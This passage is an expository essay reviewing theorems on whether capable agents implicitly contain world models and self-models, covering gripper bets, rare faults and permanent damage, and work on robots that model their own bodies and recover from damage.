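The likely reason is an inference from their definitions, not something they prove. Suppose heat makes the agent's program refuse to order a processor, whatever its inputs. With the fan off and no other cooling, refusing loses 3 on average. If the regret bound compares the agent with an undamaged one, no agent can have regret below 3, however much it knows about heat. If the bound compares it with the best agent that suffers the same damage, every agent has zero regret. Either way, the observer can't learn anything about what the agent knows from its performance.

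An observer could learn more from a decision the agent makes before the damage. Suppose heat would disrupt the agent's later choice with probability $r$, and the agent can first buy a heat shield that always prevents this. If a disrupted choice costs 3, the shield is worth $3r$. An agent that buys it at any price up to 1.2, but no higher, behaves as if $r$ were 40%. To buy well across many prices and levels of heat, it would need accurate information about how heat affects its own later decisions. This would be, at least implicitly, a self-model in the sense Bensinger wanted. But the shield works by changing what happens to the agent later, so the 2024 theorem doesn't apply to this decision.

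### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps. They vary the agent's goals and keep its environment fixed. A goal might be to reach a certain state next, to reach it eventually, or to complete a series of such sub-goals in order. The number of sub-goals in the longest series is the goal's depth. The agent's chance of achieving each goal $\psi$ up to some depth must be at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible chance:

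$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi').$$

Richens and colleagues recover the agent's knowledge by giving it either-or goals. For example, a robot's worn gripper might pick up a cup in 80% of attempts. The robot achieves its goal if it presses the left button and then at most $k$ of its next ten attempts succeed, or if it presses the right button and then more than $k$ succeed. Its choice of button therefore indicates how well it expects its gripper to work.

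The probability of more than seven successes is about 68%, and the probability of more than eight is about 38%. A robot that always made the better bet would press the right button for $k=7$ and the left one for $k=8$. The observer could infer from this change that the median is eight successes, so the gripper must work about 80% of the time.

The general result concerns $P$, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. For an agent that meets the performance bound at depth $n$, the observer's estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

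$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.8$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.006 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if it meets the bound for very deep goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals is an exception, because it needs to know which action is most likely to give the right result at the next step, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing definite about the probabilities from even an optimal agent of this kind.

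They also tried the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee. Even so, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and that error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

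*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent can't hide its ignorance by choosing at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. In the gripper test with $k=7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the robot has to press the right button at least 81% of the time to meet the bound. An observer who sees how often it presses each button can still find where its preference changes.

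Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment with less causal knowledge than it would need to handle the shifts in the 2024 theorem. For example, it could know how likely a broken fan and an overheated processor are to appear together at the next step without knowing whether either causes the other. That knowledge may be enough until someone intervenes on the fan or the processor.

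### Rare faults and permanent damage

The 2025 theorem guarantees little about an agent's knowledge of rare events. Suppose heat flips a critical bit with a probability of 0.001 per step. For goals of depth 101 with $\delta=0.1$, the theorem allows an error of about 0.0047 in the agent's estimate of that probability, almost five times the true value. The agent could therefore assign the bit flip zero probability and still be within the bound. The theorem guarantees an error below 0.001 only if the agent succeeds at goals more than 2,200 sub-goals deep.

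Permanent damage is a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state. A flat battery fits this assumption if the robot can always get it recharged, but an anvil dropped on the processor violates it because the robot can't return to its earlier states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the same assumption in part of its analysis and notes that the assumption rules out environments with permanently isolated regions.

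The proof also seems to need the assumption, since it relies on goals that the agent attempts many times. One such goal is to cut the anvil's rope ten times, with the anvil crushing the processor either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. If the first cut destroys the robot, no policy can make ten cuts, so the best possible chance of success is zero. Every agent then meets the performance bound, including one that believes anvils are harmless. Richens and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the result follows from their definitions.

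Gradual wear is also a problem, because the theorem assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, and they change as a gripper wears. Engineers could include the amount of wear in the state, so that the probabilities for each level of wear stayed fixed. But if nobody ever repairs the gripper, the robot can't return from a worn state to a new one, which violates the assumption that it can always reach every state.

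Changes to the policy itself raise the same difficulty as before. If a fault swaps two actions before they reach the motors, an observer can count the swap as part of the environment, as Wyeth does with action corruption. The theorem then implies that a sufficiently capable agent has learned about the swap. If the fault rewrites the policy, the observer is testing a different policy, whose choices may no longer reflect what the original had learned.

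### Remembering that a part has broken

A robot often can't see whether its own parts work. Nayebi extends the results to such cases and replaces the worst-case bound on performance with an average over many tests. In each test, the agent bets on what its sensors will report after a given series of actions. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

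Imagine a robot whose camera shows the same picture whether its arm is sound or broken. If it pushes a cup, the cup moves 90% of the time with a sound arm and 10% of the time with a broken one. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both. If it bets that the cup will move, it does as well as possible with the sound arm, but with the broken arm its regret is

$$1-\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx0.89.$$

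The robot's regret averages about 0.44 over the two cases, whichever way it bets or if it flips a coin. If a tenth of all tests are like this one, a robot that can't remember whether its arm has broken has an average regret of at least 0.044. Any robot with a lower regret must therefore keep some record of the damage, although the record needn't look like a description of an arm.

Nayebi proves this for hidden states of the environment in general, and the arm example applies his theorem. The theorem comes closer than the other results to showing that a capable agent needs a self-model. But he stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. A robot that is never tested with a broken arm can do perfectly well without being able to tell when its arm is broken.

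How precise the agent's knowledge has to be also depends on the tests. An agent that bets only on whether the cup will move makes the same bet whether it puts the chance at 60% or 90%. To learn the agent's estimate, an observer has to offer it choices between that bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning. Nayebi proves that if the agent has low average regret on enough of these choices, an observer can use them to work out roughly how likely the cup is to move.

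The theorem gives a reason to expect implicit self-models in policies that engineers train on many simulated bodies, some with a short leg or a weak motor. To do well on all of them without a description of its body, such a policy has to infer from experience which body it has when two look alike to its sensors but call for opposite, confident predictions. This is an extrapolation, because Nayebi's tests involve betting rather than walking. He also assumes that the agent can always report its bet correctly, but damage to a real robot's computer could change the report.

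### Robots that rebuild their self-models

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that infers its own structure from the way its movements affect its sensors. The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* describes the procedure:

1. The robot makes random movements and records two angles of tilt.
2. It generates several competing models of its body that could explain the readings.
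3. It looks for a movement about which the models disagree most, and carries it out.
4. It improves the models by a process like natural selection, and repeats the cycle.

The third step saves a lot of effort. Suppose one model has four whole legs, another has a short front leg and a third has a short back leg. If all three predict a tilt of 5 degrees after a movement, the robot would learn little by trying it. If they predict 2, 9 and −6 degrees after a different movement, a single trial could eliminate two of them.

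The robot then uses its best model to work out how to walk. When Bongard and colleagues removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models and found a different gait. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots would have needed hundreds of thousands of movements to recover by trial and error. A robot exploring another planet couldn't safely make that many, he said, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

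This robot resembles Cai in some ways. It tries to discover its own structure, and it can consider an idea about its body without acting on it. Its engineers didn't have to list in advance every way a leg might break, but they did have to give it a way to generate candidate bodies. It couldn't identify damage that none of those candidates could represent.

Later work has replaced tilt sensors with cameras. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson trained robots to simulate their own bodies from short videos of their movements. Here too, the robots could run the simulation forward to see where a movement would take them, so they could use it to plan. They could also use it to detect damage and recover from it.

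A robot that watches itself has to identify which moving object in the picture is its own body. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) addresses this by matching what a robot senses of its own posture with what it sees. Like a bridge hypothesis, this match links the robot's internal signals to a particular physical object. *BendGS* (2026) applies self-modelling to continuum robots, which bend along their length like an elephant's trunk and so are harder to describe as a few rigid parts joined together.

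### Recovering without a diagnosis

A robot can also recover without finding out what has broken. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, describes a method called Intelligent Trial and Error. Before the robot goes into service, a computer generates thousands of different behaviours for it and predicts how well each will perform. If the robot is damaged, it uses these predictions to choose which behaviours to try, and stops when it finds one that works well enough.

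Suppose the best stored gait should move the robot at 30 centimetres per second, but a broken leg slows it to 5. The robot lowers its predicted speeds for that gait and similar ones, then tries a different kind of gait that looks promising. It may find one that puts little weight on the broken leg, without ever representing that the leg is broken.

Cully and colleagues tested the method on a legged robot with five kinds of damage and on a robotic arm with joints broken in 14 ways. The robots adapted in less than two minutes. This is strong evidence that a machine can recover from varied damage without diagnosing it or having a separate plan for each kind.

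The stored predictions describe how this particular robot performs, so they already contain a good deal of information about its body, and the result isn't evidence that a robot can recover without such knowledge. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) shows this dependence more clearly. Its method relies heavily on an accurate simulator of the intact robot, which it uses to generate hundreds of behaviours in advance. The damaged robot then learns by trial and error while it carries on with its task. In the paper's experiments, robots recovered most of their ability to move around among obstacles, and nobody had to return them to a starting position between trials.

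The robots and injuries differ between these experiments, so we can't tell from the recovery times which approach is better. A fairer test would compare an explicit self-model, a stock of behaviours and a policy trained on varied bodies, using the same robot and the same injuries, including some absent from the policy's training. A trained policy might respond faster to familiar damage because it wouldn't need to search for a new gait. An explicit model might do better with unfamiliar damage if its candidate models could represent the change.

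### Recovery and prevention

An explicit self-model, an implicit one and a stock of fallback behaviours can all get a limping robot home, but they give it different abilities:

| | Explicit self-model | Self-model implicit in a policy | Stock of fallback behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot stores | A description of its body that it can use to predict movements | Memories that lead it to act differently with different bodies | Behaviours, with a prediction of how well each works |
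| What it does after damage | Infers what has changed and plans around it | Adjusts, if its training included similar changes | Tries behaviours until one works |
| How it could avoid damage it has never had | By predicting what an accident would do to it, if the model covers that part | By generalizing from dangers in its training | The stock alone doesn't help |

The last row matters most for Bensinger's claim. In the damage experiments, the researchers damage the robot and it finds a new way to move. A robot could be very good at this and still walk off a cliff, because it has never had to predict which actions would break its legs. It would not learn to avoid such dangers from a list of gaits, though it might learn to avoid some of them from pain signals.

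An implicit self-model is also less useful for judging proposed changes. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer might be able to work out from a robot's policy how a weak motor affects its movements, even though the robot can't use that information when someone offers it a new motor. With an explicit model, the robot could compare the two motors before accepting the change.

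Each recovery method also needs a working computer. Bongard's robot uses one to generate and compare its self-models, and Cully's uses one to choose the next behaviour and measure the result. A broken leg doesn't affect these calculations, but if a fault in the computer made it rank bad gaits above good ones, Cully's robot could find a gait that worked and then reject it.
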